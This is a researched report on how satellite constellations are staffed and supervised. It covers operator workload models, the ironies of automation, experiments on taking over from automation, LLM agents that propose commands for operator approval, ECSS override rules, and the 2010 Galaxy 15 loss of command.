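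Automation probably doesn't explain all of the speedup, because the 2019 launch was the first of a new Dove design and the team had to learn how it behaved. The figures also count days and contacts, not hours of work. A satellite can wait weeks for a free antenna without occupying anyone, so a ninefold gain in speed does not imply a ninefold saving in labour.

### The German model of a 330-satellite fleet

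Pizzuto and Ziegler wanted to estimate the staff for a future constellation of 330 navigation satellites in low orbit. They needed a launch schedule and a figure for how many satellites one operator could handle each year. The size of the team then follows:

operators = satellites in orbit / satellites per operator

They took launch schedules from existing constellations. SpaceX's Starlink had launched every 31 days on average and OneWeb, another internet constellation, every 76 days, while the other fleets they studied launched roughly every four to six months. To estimate satellites per operator, they divided the number of satellites by the estimated team size in successive years at Iridium, at SkySat and at a large constellation they do not name. They fitted a straight line to each constellation's ratios, extended it to cover twelve years, and averaged the three lines. The resulting team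 sizes imply a little under one satellite per operator in the first year, rising by about 1.3 a year to nearly 13 in the tenth.

| Launch pace taken from | Years to complete the fleet | Operators in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 1 | 350 | 146 | 53 | 26 |
| OneWeb | 2 | 284 | 146 | 53 | 26 |
| Planet | 5 | 108 | 72 | 53 | 26 |
| Iridium | 7 | 63 | 46 | 39 | 26 |

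Fast launching requires more staff because most of the satellites arrive while each operator can handle only one or two. Over ten years, operations take about 813 person-years of work at the OneWeb pace and about 393 at the Iridium pace. An owner who launches slowly needs less than half the labour but waits seven years for the full service.

These numbers are based on very little data. The Iridium line relies on the reconstructed headcount, and the points for the unnamed constellation are three years of projections made before its deployment. Pizzuto and Ziegler left out Planet's Doves because the company's papers contained conflicting information. They also acknowledge that the model ignores differences in satellite complexity. If the unnamed constellation's line is used instead of the average, the number of people needed in the first year at the OneWeb pace falls from 284 to 113.

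The model also assumes that the number of satellites per operator depends only on the years since the first launch, so all four schedules end at 26 people, however they began. Pizzuto and Ziegler argue that slower launches give a team more time to automate. This is plausible, but their model cannot test it because automation advances at the same rate in every case. The first-year staffing figures are probably too high because they rest partly on very small fleets. In 2013, SkySat had eight people looking after one satellite because a control room needs a minimum staff, so that ratio cannot be used to estimate how many operators 200 satellites need.

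Machine learning would probably do little to lower the early peak. Pizzuto and Ziegler say it is not unusual to collect twelve months of telemetry before training software to detect anomalies, and by then much of a fast-growing fleet would already be in orbit.

### Fan-out

Researchers who study how one person controls several robots use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles that person can supervise. Interaction time (IT) is how long a vehicle needs the person's attention, and neglect time (NT) is how long it can then run acceptably without any. A full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the vehicle occupies the person for only the IT part of it, so

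fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A drone that needs one minute of attention and then flies alone for nine has a fan-out of 10. Better automation mostly lengthens the neglect time, while clearer displays shorten the interaction time. The formula assumes that the vehicles need attention one after another. If two need it at once, one has to wait, so some versions of the formula add waiting time to the interaction time, which lowers the fan-out.

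Suppose each satellite needs 3 minutes of an operator's time a day, and the operator has six hours a day for this work after meetings and breaks. The operator can then look after 360 / 3 = 120 satellites. The formula gives the same answer with a neglect time of 357 working minutes: 357 / 3 + 1 = 120.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the 3-minute figure. Planet spent 30 minutes a day monitoring about 200 Doves, or nine seconds per satellite. At that rate, one operator could look after 2,400. Yet Planet had a small team of engineers for less than a tenth as many satellites, because monitoring was only part of their work.

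### One fault on a hundred satellites

If the same fault hits 100 of the 120 satellites and each needs 30 minutes of work, the job takes 50 hours, which is more than eight of the operator's six-hour days. If the operator also spends an hour a day on the 20 healthy satellites, it takes ten days. But if this happens once a year, it adds only about eight minutes a day to the average workload, so an owner who hires according to the average will hardly allow for it.

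Average workload is therefore the wrong basis for staffing. An owner needs to know how many satellites could fail together and how soon they must be working again. If they can stay in safe mode for two weeks, one operator may be enough. If they must be recovered within 12 hours, the same 50 hours of work needs at least five people throughout. It may also need more antennas, because 30 minutes of contact with each satellite could take three ten-minute passes, or 300 passes in all.

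Operators might not need to repair 100 identical satellites separately. If an engineer took four hours to find the cause and write a script, and then two minutes to check each satellite, the whole job would take less than seven and a half hours. Howard and colleagues describe a constellation whose satellites were prone to spontaneous power switching, a fault that took up most of the operators' monitoring and response time. The response had become so routine that the team automated it with ground software that checked more than one telemetry reading before acting.

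But that team already knew the fault well. When a fault is new, someone first has to understand it and test the remedy, and a script that works on one satellite may not work on another. Howard and colleagues expected satellites to differ more as they aged, so that older fleets would need more procedures for individual satellites and more staff.

### OneWeb in 2026

Recent staffing figures from satellite owners are scarce, but Eutelsat, the European company that owns OneWeb, has published some. Kroboth (2026), in *Mission Assurance for Large Constellations Operations*, gives about 70 people for 654 satellites in low orbit, or a little over nine satellites each. This is fairly close to the 7.5 satellites per operator that the German model predicts for the sixth year; OneWeb began launching its production satellites in February 2020. Eutelsat also has about 60 people for 34 geostationary satellites,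 or fewer than 0.6 satellites each, so a single ratio could not describe both fleets.

On a typical night or weekend, only a mission director and an operations engineer are on duty for the low-orbit fleet, with another operations engineer and an orbit specialist on standby. That makes 327 satellites for each person on duty. Every day the ground system handles about 10,000 contacts and runs about 50,000 procedures, of which 97.7 per cent succeed. About 1,150 a day fail, which is too many for two people to investigate one by one, so most of the failures must be harmless or left to software.

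Eutelsat aims for each satellite to be available 99.95 per cent of the time, which allows 4.4 hours of downtime a year. A recovery that involves people takes 12 hours on average, equal to more than two and a half years of that allowance. Hiring more operators for the night shift would not be enough to meet the target unless they made recoveries much faster, so the company has to prevent most faults or let software correct them.

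OneWeb also tries to limit how many satellites can fail together by introducing changes in stages. Its satellites fly in 12 orbital planes with different sunlight and temperatures, and each satellite has its own calibration, wear and sometimes broken hardware. Kroboth says testing every combination is not realistic. Engineers therefore try a change on a simulator, then on real flight hardware on the ground, and then on a satellite that carries no customer traffic. They then send it to the spare satellites, a single satellite in service, one in each plane, and finally a whole plane.

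If a bad update reached all of the roughly 55 satellites in one plane and each needed 30 minutes of work, the repair would take about 27 hours, compared with 327 hours if the update had gone to the whole fleet at once. Gradual release does not protect against a design flaw that every satellite has carried since launch, or against a solar storm that reaches all 12 planes on the same day.

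## What supervising automation does to the people who must step in

The two people on OneWeb's night shift leave nearly everything to software. If it fails in a way nobody planned for, they have to work out what has happened and take over. How well they do this depends partly on how they spent the months before. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits.

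Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who see operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to people. That usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. The irony, she argued, is that good automation gives operators little to do, which leaves them unprepared for the rare occasions when they have to act.

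### How operators lose the ability to step in

Operators who supervise automation first lose practice at manual control. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators changing a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output settled smoothly, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for some years may perform like a beginner. Operators who are out of practice may also misread the plant, because they cannot tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

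Satellite operators seldom steer anything by hand, so they will probably lose more knowledge than dexterity. People remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Planet's operators were like that first generation, because they read every SkySat log before software took over the task.

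Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm, but nobody may notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Operators who neither practise nor pay close attention understand the system's current state less well. In plants under manual control, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used that time to form predictions and plans, which nobody can read off a screen of current values. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes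 a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed as well, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A satellite might similarly hide a weakening reaction wheel by working its other wheels harder.

When the automation fails and the operator must take over, something is wrong with the process, so the usual actions may not work. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But the operator is out of practice, has only just started looking at the problem, and has to check the state of the system before making any decision.

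How much this matters depends on the time available. Bainbridge thought people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, and a reliable automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. The difficult cases lie in between, where a person has minutes to stabilise something that cannot simply be stopped. Safe mode gives most satellites a simple, inexpensive way to shut down, while a rocket needs the fast automatic response. Satellite operators are most exposed to the difficult cases when safe mode does not work, as on Integral, or when a draining battery limits their time.

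### Over-trust, alarms and approval by habit

Kaber and Endsley use "complacency" to mean the tendency to trust automation to work flawlessly. It develops most easily when the automation is highly reliable. In 1987 an MD-80 airliner crashed after taking off from Detroit with its wing flaps and slats in the wrong position, and only one person on board survived. The crew had relied on an automatic system to warn them and did not check for themselves, but the system failed.

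Carelessness only partly explains why operators stop checking automation. If software is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who checks it every time will almost always find nothing, and has other work to do. Trusting the software is reasonable on average but dangerous the one time it is wrong, and the operator cannot tell in advance when that will be.

Alarms should direct operators to a fault, but only if there are few of them. Bainbridge thought that operators of a large plant needed alarms, and preferably some automatic analysis of them, to find the right part of the plant quickly, but she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. OneWeb's night shift could hardly cope if every failed procedure set off an alarm. But dealing with frequent alarms also gives operators regular experience of thinking about the system, and filtering reduces that experience. Bainbridge's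 "final irony" was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

Requiring an operator to approve a computer's proposed actions may not protect against over-trust. Kaber and Endsley describe someone who watches these proposals and accepts or rejects them as a passive information processor, who may understand the situation too poorly to take over when necessary. Bainbridge had a more basic objection. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the person cannot check that decision in real time. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and a wrong proposal may look acceptable too.

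Together with a heavy workload, this gives good reason to expect that operators will approve proposals by habit. To find out how often they do, an experimenter would have to mix wrong proposals with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operators reject. On the related question of blame, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) points out that turning an active controller into a passive monitor is especially problematic if society still holds that person responsible for the outcome.

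### Experiments on taking over

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

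Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen before the boxes reached it. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each. The students handled the most boxes when the computer carried out the actions but the students devised the strategy. They handled fewer when the computer also helped with strategy.

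Process control is closer to satellite work, because operators have to keep several measurements within limits. For *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) built a simulated chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre. Sixteen of the laboratory's employees, four of whom had experience of process control, kept seven measurements in range. After a day of training, they did 20-minute runs on four further days. Each run contained two changes in customer demand and two faults, such as a pump that slowed gradually without explicit warning.

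The participants tried four arrangements. The table shows how many seconds, on average, at least one measurement was out of range during the minute after each event.

| Arrangement | After a change in demand | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate: software proposes actions, the person chooses, software carries them out | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable: the person can hand over any of four groups of tasks | 2.2 | 11.9 |
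| Automatic: the person watches and steps in if needed | 1.0 | 16.7 |

More automation gave better control in normal operation but worse control after a fault. After a fault, the plant spent almost three times as long out of range under full automation as under manual control. Safety shutdowns after faults were also about twice as common under full automation, but this is weak evidence because one participant had 23 of them, probably close to half the total.

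Awareness was harder to measure than control. Le Blanc and colleagues froze the simulation at intervals and asked participants which measurements were out of range. Participants nearly always knew, though they scored slightly lower under manual control than under the other arrangements. Le Blanc and colleagues suggest that the question was easier when automation had kept everything in range, because the answer was "nothing". A high score may therefore reflect the state of the plant more than the participant's awareness.

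The broadest summary is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues statistically combined results from 18 experiments. They ranked the arrangements in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how consistently each outcome changed with that ranking, on a scale from −1 (always fell) to +1 (always rose), with 0 meaning no consistent direction. With more automation, routine performance tended to improve (about +0.51 on average), but performance after the automation failed tended to get worse (about −0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), as did workload (−0.24), although the workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

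These values measure consistency, so a satellite owner cannot use them to estimate how many minutes an operator would need to take over. In the meta-analysis, the harmful effects were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. This suggests that software that recommends a command would pose more risk to the operator's awareness than software that sorts telemetry, which would be fairly safe.

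Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any of this applies to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In these four experiments, with more automation, airline pilots in a full simulator did better in routine work, the military personnel did worse, and air traffic controllers showed no consistent trend on any measure. They add their own experiment, then unpublished, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation did not consistently change the operators' routine performance or workload, and their situation awareness improved.

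This is a serious objection, because a nuclear control room, with its trained crew, written procedures and alarms, resembles satellite control far more than coloured boxes do. But it barely addresses the most important question, which is how experts perform after the automation fails. Of the five experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning list, only the one with air traffic controllers measured this. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that there is little evidence of a decline among experts, but not that experts are immune to it.

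All of these experiments were also short. A run of 20 minutes, or even four days of runs, can show what happens to attention and awareness, but not what five years of watching does to a skill. The experiments therefore give little support to Bainbridge's point about lost practice, although it may be the most relevant one for an operator who sees a serious failure every few years. The simulated tasks also differ from satellite operations. A person at a simulated plant gets continuous readings and acts at once, whereas a satellite operator may have a ten-minute pass and then hours to think.

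### What air traffic control can and cannot teach

*Human Factors for Space Operators* (Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE and its partners, draws on air traffic control. Air traffic controllers and the people who watch for collisions in orbit both depend on technology, keep watch around the clock and move between quiet and busy periods. Stilwell and colleagues say that military space operations take care to keep staff trained and rested, but that commercial operators lack comparable institutions.

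The findings on fatigue carry over to space operations most convincingly. In people who sleep at night, alertness dips roughly between three and five in the morning, and again twelve hours later. Performance also declines the longer someone stays on one task, and monotonous or partly automated tasks cause more mental fatigue than intense ones. Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer signals as their watch went on. There is no obvious reason why satellite operators would differ physically, so an owner can apply these findings to night shifts without waiting for a space-specific study.

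Experience in aviation also shows that as people move from doing a job to monitoring it, they see less of what goes wrong, so their reports become a poorer source of safety information. Stilwell and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more data from the machines themselves. They also recommend letting operators report mistakes without punishment and creating an international database of anonymous performance data.

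The comparison with air traffic control is weaker for takeover itself, because a controller follows aircraft continuously, while a satellite operator may have to wait half a day for the next command pass. Stilwell and colleagues give no error rates, takeover times or workload scores from satellite control rooms, so they cannot show how large the problem is there. Their claim that "satellites don't have accidents in orbit; people fail on the ground" also overstates the human share of failures, since nobody on the ground caused Integral's reaction wheel to switch off.

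A closer case comes from space robotics, where Li, Wickens and colleagues tested automation in simulated control of a robotic arm, in both routine and abnormal scenarios. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, they note that researchers had studied choices about automation in aviation and medicine but not extensively in space. But moving an arm is continuous work with the hands and eyes, quite unlike finding out why one satellite in several hundred has stopped charging its battery.

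### Language models that ask for permission

Unlike rule-based automation, a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text, has no list of fixed rules that a patient operator could read. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, connected language models to a NASA satellite simulator at the German Aerospace Center. In their prototype, the models ran on local computers and acted as agents, meaning they could call other programs to fetch telemetry, look up documents and send commands.

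The prototype divides the work among three agents. The telemetry agent compares incoming values with limits engineers have set, so detection still follows fixed rules. The reporting agent uses a language model to write short summaries of the satellite's condition. The procedure agent searches the operating documents for relevant passages and uses them to diagnose faults and propose commands. It must display any command that would change the spacecraft's state, along with its reasons, and wait for the operator to click "Confirm" or "Reject".

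Campanelli and Hiebl demonstrated the system on a single fault. An operator reduced the output of a simulated solar panel, and the battery voltage fell to 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24. The telemetry agent raised an alert. When the operator asked for a diagnosis, the procedure agent reported that the satellite was generating too little power, because the solar array's voltage was low even in sunlight, and recommended switching off non-essential equipment. The operator asked for the procedure, read the proposed command and confirmed it. The equipment switched off, and the battery drained more slowly or levelled out.

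This shows that the parts can work together, from the alert to the command, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can diagnose faults. The published account of the agent's reasoning mentions "the recently simulated panel degradation", which an agent on a real mission could not know about. The documents also contained the correct response, so the test did not require the agent to handle an undocumented fault.

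Campanelli and Hiebl also did not measure the quality of the human approval. They describe an operator causing the fault and an operator approving the remedy. If the same person did both, that person knew the answer in advance. The demonstration included only one proposal, which was correct, so an operator who clicked "Confirm" without reading it would have produced the same result as a careful one. They list the effectiveness of human involvement, diagnostic accuracy and speed among the things they still have to measure.

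They nevertheless call the confirmation step a critical layer of safety. It prevents the agent from sending a command without approval, but the operator must still recognize a bad command, and the reasons the operator sees are written by the same agent that chose it. If the agent has misread the telemetry, its fluent explanation will probably contain the same mistake. A fairer trial would give a mixture of sound and unsound proposals to operators who had not set up the fault, and record how often they rejected the unsound ones and whether they looked at the telemetry first.

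Campanelli and Hiebl report that ESA has already deployed an assistant based on a language model on operational missions, where it helps flight controllers investigate anomalies by relating telemetry to historical data. If the assistant only advises, people still send the commands, but it crosses the boundary that worried Onnasch and colleagues once it recommends what to do.

### Keeping people ready

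Some evidence supports simulator drills as a remedy for lost practice. In the Idaho experiment, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, even though participants had already trained until they were competent. They tended to do worst on their first run of each day and best on their third. Le Blanc and colleagues did not have enough data to examine this pattern properly, but it is worrying for an on-call engineer, who must step in without a warm-up run.

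However, those participants kept meeting the same kinds of fault. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that learning to recognise familiar faults does not teach people to handle others. She recommended training people in general strategies, using events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Drills in following procedures also have limited value, because operators are there partly to cope when the procedures do not fit. Knowing about the automation itself may also help. In *What Do We Tell Drivers*, Casner (2019) recounts how cockpit automation prevented many common crashes but caused new kinds, and stresses the part that a concerted effort to educate pilots played in the airlines' response.

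Bainbridge suggested that operators run the system manually for part of every shift to get practice on the real system, and added that anyone who dismissed the idea would have to provide a simulator instead. The Idaho results support this only indirectly. People who were already in manual control when a fault occurred coped best, but that does not show that an hour of manual practice helps with a fault days later. The practice would also have a drawback, because manual control was clearly worse in normal operation. A satellite owner could limit the risk by having operators practise on a spare satellite, and could hardly run a whole fleet manually.

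Displays that show the reasons for the automation's actions are meant to help operators understand the system better. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports Mica Endsley's advice that interfaces should make the automation understandable and predictable, and make it obvious when control passes to a person. This is a recommendation, not a test result. Bainbridge similarly argued that a computer must make decisions by a method and at a pace that operators can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. But she also cited a study in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She also suspected that people might learn less from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

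Automation that varies with workload is meant to keep people involved when they have time and relieve them when they do not. Either the software decides when to take over a task (adaptive automation) or the operator does (adaptable automation). Bainbridge describes early studies in which an autopilot improved control in a busy simulated cockpit, although people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. This suggests reserving automation for busy periods. To do that, the software has to estimate a person's workload as it changes, and the person has to know at every moment which tasks the software has taken. If the person does not know, each may leave the same task to the other.

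Le Blanc and colleagues tested the adaptable arrangement because they hoped it would combine the performance of full automation with the alertness of manual control. An earlier experiment with 101 psychology students had found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate arrangements. In the later experiment, the adaptable arrangement came close to full automation in normal operation but was much worse than the intermediate one after a fault, at 11.9 seconds compared with 7.0. Operators who can hand over tasks may hand over the work that keeps them informed. The intermediate arrangement kept people nearly as ready as manual control did, but it gave up most of the benefit of automation in normal operation. It also required them to choose every action themselves, which is feasible for seven measurements in one plant but not for 654 satellites.

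## Keeping the ground able to interrupt: response times, switches and reporting

Even an alert, well-practised operator may learn of a fault too late or find that the satellite no longer responds to commands. Engineers therefore have to design for human intervention, as they do for power and temperature, and they first need to know how long intervention takes.

### How long a response takes

After a fault begins, the ground may have to wait for contact. Someone then has to notice the fault, find out what it is, decide what to do and send a command. People can prevent the harm only if

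waiting + noticing + diagnosing + deciding + sending < time until the fault does harm

Response time starts when the fault begins, which may be long before an alarm sounds in the control room. If a pass ends before the command is ready, the response time also includes the wait for the next pass.

Suppose a satellite in low orbit has a ten-minute pass every 90 minutes, and its battery can run it for 60 minutes after the solar panels stop charging it. If the panels stop just after a pass, the battery will have been flat for 20 minutes when the next pass begins. A team that had rehearsed the fault might need only five minutes to notice it and send the right command, but it would still be too late for a third of such faults, those that begin between the middle of a pass and 25 minutes after its end. A team that needed 20 minutes would always be too late, because the pass would end before it was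 ready and the battery would be flat by the next one.

The satellite therefore has to respond first, but it doesn't have to repair anything. If onboard software immediately switches off enough equipment to cut power use to a quarter, the battery lasts four hours. Operators on the ground learn of the fault within 90 minutes, work on it until the next pass, and send a command within about three hours of the fault, when the battery has about an hour left.

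Satellite owners can also shorten the response time. More antennas reduce the wait for contact, and written procedures make decisions faster. But at OneWeb, a recovery that involves people takes 12 hours on average, and many must take longer. Saving a few minutes on each step would matter less there than building satellites that can safely wait a day or two.

### The European rules

The ECSS standard defines levels of autonomy and also sets rules that keep ground operators able to intervene, mostly in its clauses on configuration (5.6), general autonomy (5.7.2) and fault management (5.7.5). The current edition replaced one from 2008. ECSS expects each mission to adapt the standard, so a particular spacecraft may not follow every rule.

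One rule turns the inequality into a design requirement. Outside critical phases, a spacecraft must never need the ground to react in less than a stated number of hours. A separate limit applies to critical phases, such as the period just after separation from the rocket. Any fault that could do harm sooner needs an onboard response. The standard leaves both numbers to the mission, and they largely determine staffing. A two-hour limit implies frequent passes and people on duty at all times, while a 72-hour limit would allow the control room to be empty over a weekend.

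Similarly, ECSS defines safe mode as a state that the spacecraft can sustain for significantly longer than the ground takes to react. For deep-space missions, it recommends at least ten days plus the longest period when the Sun is between the spacecraft and the Earth.

The ground has a separate on/off switch for each autonomous function, except passive devices such as fuses. These switches matter most when software acts on a false reading, because it may repeat the same wrong action until someone stops it, and correcting the code could take weeks. Without separate switches, operators might have to turn off every protection to stop one. If a protection relies on several sensors, the ground can disconnect the faulty sensor and keep the others. Functions that run in both normal operation and safe mode need a switch for each mode, so that operators can turn off a troublesome function in normal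 operation and still have it in an emergency.

To use these switches sensibly, operators have to know why the software acted. ECSS requires that the ground be able to read every value an autonomous function uses, including its limits. Suppose engineers wanted a satellite to enter safe mode when its battery fell to 23.5 volts, but someone loaded 25.3. The satellite would enter safe mode with a healthy battery, and operators who saw only the voltage would not know why. If they could also read the stored limit, they could find the error and correct it with an ordinary command, without rewriting any software.

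Other rules give operators data that the onboard software has not interpreted. Operators can request raw sensor data, and telemetry must let them work out the spacecraft's orientation independently of the onboard estimate. This partly meets Bainbridge's objection that a person cannot check a computer's decision in real time. The check still comes late, but it does not depend on the computer's conclusions. ECSS also forbids a monitoring function from sending the same report every time it finds the same failure, because a check that ran once a second could otherwise produce 3,600 identical alarms in an hour.

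Commands from the ground can conflict with actions taken by the satellite's software. Operators might schedule a thruster burn for 14:00, and at 13:58 the software might find a fault in the orientation control and switch to a backup unit. If the schedule kept running, the satellite could fire its thrusters while pointing the wrong way. The standard requires a way to avoid or recover from such conflicts, and mentions suspending the schedule as one option. After a suspension, the satellite must not carry out commands whose time has passed, or it might make the 14:00 burn at 14:20. Each command must also identify its source, so engineers can later tell whether a person or the software issued it.

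Ground commands do not always take precedence over the spacecraft's own actions. Once a spacecraft has begun to enter safe mode, only high-priority commands that go straight to the hardware can interrupt it. This prevents a badly timed command, perhaps from an operator who has not yet seen the fault, from disrupting the switch to safe mode.

A spacecraft must also reject mode changes that its designers did not provide for or whose preconditions are not met. But ECSS requires that the ground be able to force any of these changes in exceptional circumstances. Its example is the end of a satellite's life, when operators remove the remaining sources of energy, such as fuel and battery charge, which software that protects the power supply would otherwise counteract. According to the standard, a forced change voids the requirements on the spacecraft's safety, so operators can no longer rely on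 the builders' assurances.

### What an override can cost

Operators can easily forget to switch a protection back on. Suppose a faulty sensor twice sends the low-orbit satellite into safe mode, and operators switch off its low-battery response while engineers prepare a correction. The correction works, but nobody restores the response. The satellite still appears normal, because the response acts only when the battery is low. When the solar panels fail six months later, the battery lasts only 60 minutes, and operators on the ground will probably intervene too late.

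In normal modes, ECSS requires a function that the ground has disabled to stay disabled until the ground enables it again. This prevents the software from undoing an operator's decision at the next change of mode, but operators have to remember what they switched off. A timer that restored the function after a week would break this rule and might restore a faulty function at a bad moment, though it would help if the team had forgotten.

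The standard instead requires regular telemetry to show which monitoring functions and recovery actions are on. An operator might easily miss one "off" among thousands of values, so ground software should compare the settings with an approved list and raise an alarm if they differ. For a fleet of several hundred satellites, this automatic check is probably the only practical way to keep track.

ECSS also limits when protections are switched off. Test modes must not require operators to disable fault management, and no normal operation may require them to block safe mode. The software must not leave the spacecraft unprotected when it changes the configuration, except in a last fallback after several attempts. So when a spacecraft is unprotected, it is usually because someone on the ground chose to switch its protections off.

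Forced commands carry a more immediate risk. Blocking a forbidden change is most useful when operators have misunderstood the spacecraft's condition, but they may also be most certain then that the software is wrong. If they force the change, no other safeguard keeps their mistake from affecting the hardware.

Operators are sometimes right to override the automation. Integral's safe mode relied on thrusters that no longer worked, and its controllers saved it by commanding the reaction wheels themselves. If the spacecraft had been designed to allow only automatic recovery, it would probably have been lost. The ground therefore needs a way to override the automation, even though some operators will misuse it. ECSS even lets the ground disable automatic entry into safe mode, which it describes as a critical last resort. ECSS gives no figures for how often overrides save or damage spacecraft.

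### Two-step protection

The usual safeguard against a mistaken command is to require two separate commands. ECSS states that no single command, executed at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration, may lead to the loss of the mission. Functions that could permanently damage the mission need at least two separate command actions. For example, to set off a small explosive charge that releases a part, operators first send "arm" and then "fire". To disable automatic safe mode, they might first unlock the setting and then switch it off. This method can also protect the limits and recovery actions used in fault management.

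When the ground loads a critical value into a hardware register, the second command also lets operators check the first. They load the number, read it back in telemetry and only then command the spacecraft to use it, so they can still correct a mistake such as typing 25.3 instead of 23.5.

A related rule bans commands that reverse a setting each time they arrive. Suppose one command switches a heater on if it is off, and off if it is on. An operator who sees no confirmation and resends it may unknowingly undo the first command. With separate "on" and "off" commands, sending one twice does no harm.

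Requiring separate "unlock" and "disable" commands to turn off a protection guards well against slips and stray commands, but hardly at all against a wrong diagnosis. An operator who believes the protection is faulty will send both. A ground script can also defeat the purpose by sending both without a pause. The second command adds the most protection when someone checks the telemetry before sending it, preferably a person who did not propose the change.

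That check takes time, and a pass may last only ten minutes, so it makes sense to require two steps for removing a protection but only one for reaching a safe state. The standard allows for this difference. It requires that a single command can put any subsystem or instrument into one of its predefined modes, and that payloads, the equipment that does a satellite's actual job, enter a safe state on a specific command.

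### Galaxy 15, 2010

All these switches work only if the spacecraft still accepts commands. Galaxy 15, a geostationary satellite owned by the telecommunications company Intelsat, relayed television to North America and carried a navigation payload for the FAA. It stopped responding to the ground at 09:48 UTC on 5 April 2010, according to a team from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010). The operators could no longer control the satellite, even though it was always within range of a ground antenna and they did not have to wait for a pass.

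The television payload kept working, which SpaceNews reported gave Intelsat time to move another satellite into place without interrupting the service. But a geostationary satellite has to correct its orbit regularly, and without commands Galaxy 15 began to drift along the equator past other satellites. Weeden (2011) explained in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, a presentation to a United Nations committee, that the payload could rebroadcast any signal it received in its frequency band, including signals that customers were sending to the satellites it passed. If the payload had failed too, Galaxy 15 would still have drifted, but it would not have threatened transmissions to other satellites.

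Intelsat and the owners of neighbouring satellites had to work around Galaxy 15, which none of them could switch off. According to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (2011), a Space News report on an Intelsat briefing, they moved satellites or rerouted signals during 15 fly-bys, and Galaxy 15 twice came within 0.4 degrees of another satellite. Weeden knew of only one case of interference, a minor interruption in early December to weather data on its way to NOAA. The drift also carried the navigation payload out of position, and the FAA could not provide the expected service to air traffic in Alaska.

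Engineers expected Galaxy 15 to lose its orientation towards the Earth eventually, run out of power and reset itself. This happened months later than they had predicted. For more than eight months, the satellite kept itself pointed and powered, which prevented the reset needed to restore control. On 23 December the battery drained completely and the command unit reset "as it was designed to do", according to Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. The satellite soon accepted commands again, and the operators put it into safe mode.

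A satellite can therefore be in good working order and still be out of control. Ordinary checks on Galaxy 15's power, temperature and orientation would have found little wrong for most of that time. The satellite could have detected this kind of failure only by checking whether it was still under command from the ground.

The repair was simple once operators regained control. Intelsat returned Galaxy 15 to operation as a spare in mid-February 2011, with almost no loss of the satellite's expected life. The company thought the extra labour and ground equipment had probably cost less than $1 million. In 2010 it had recorded $110.6 million in write-downs for failures on Galaxy 15 and another satellite.

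The original cause remains partly in dispute. Orbital Sciences, the manufacturer, blamed violent solar activity. Denig and colleagues found nothing remarkable on the Sun, but a large disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field had greatly increased the number of energetic electrons near the satellite 48 minutes before the failure. Such electrons can build up an electric charge on a spacecraft. Intelsat later concluded that an electrostatic discharge had upset the onboard software, but ruled out the Sun as a cause. Both accounts are compatible with a discharge, but may differ on the source of the charge.

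### A timer for silence

Intelsat and Orbital prepared three software changes. According to the Space News report, these were mainly meant to keep the satellite responsive after a similar discharge and to shut down its communications payload if it received no specific ground commands for 21 days. With such a timer in 2010, the payload would have shut down around 26 April, a few days before Intelsat reported that the drifting satellite threatened neighbouring satellites.

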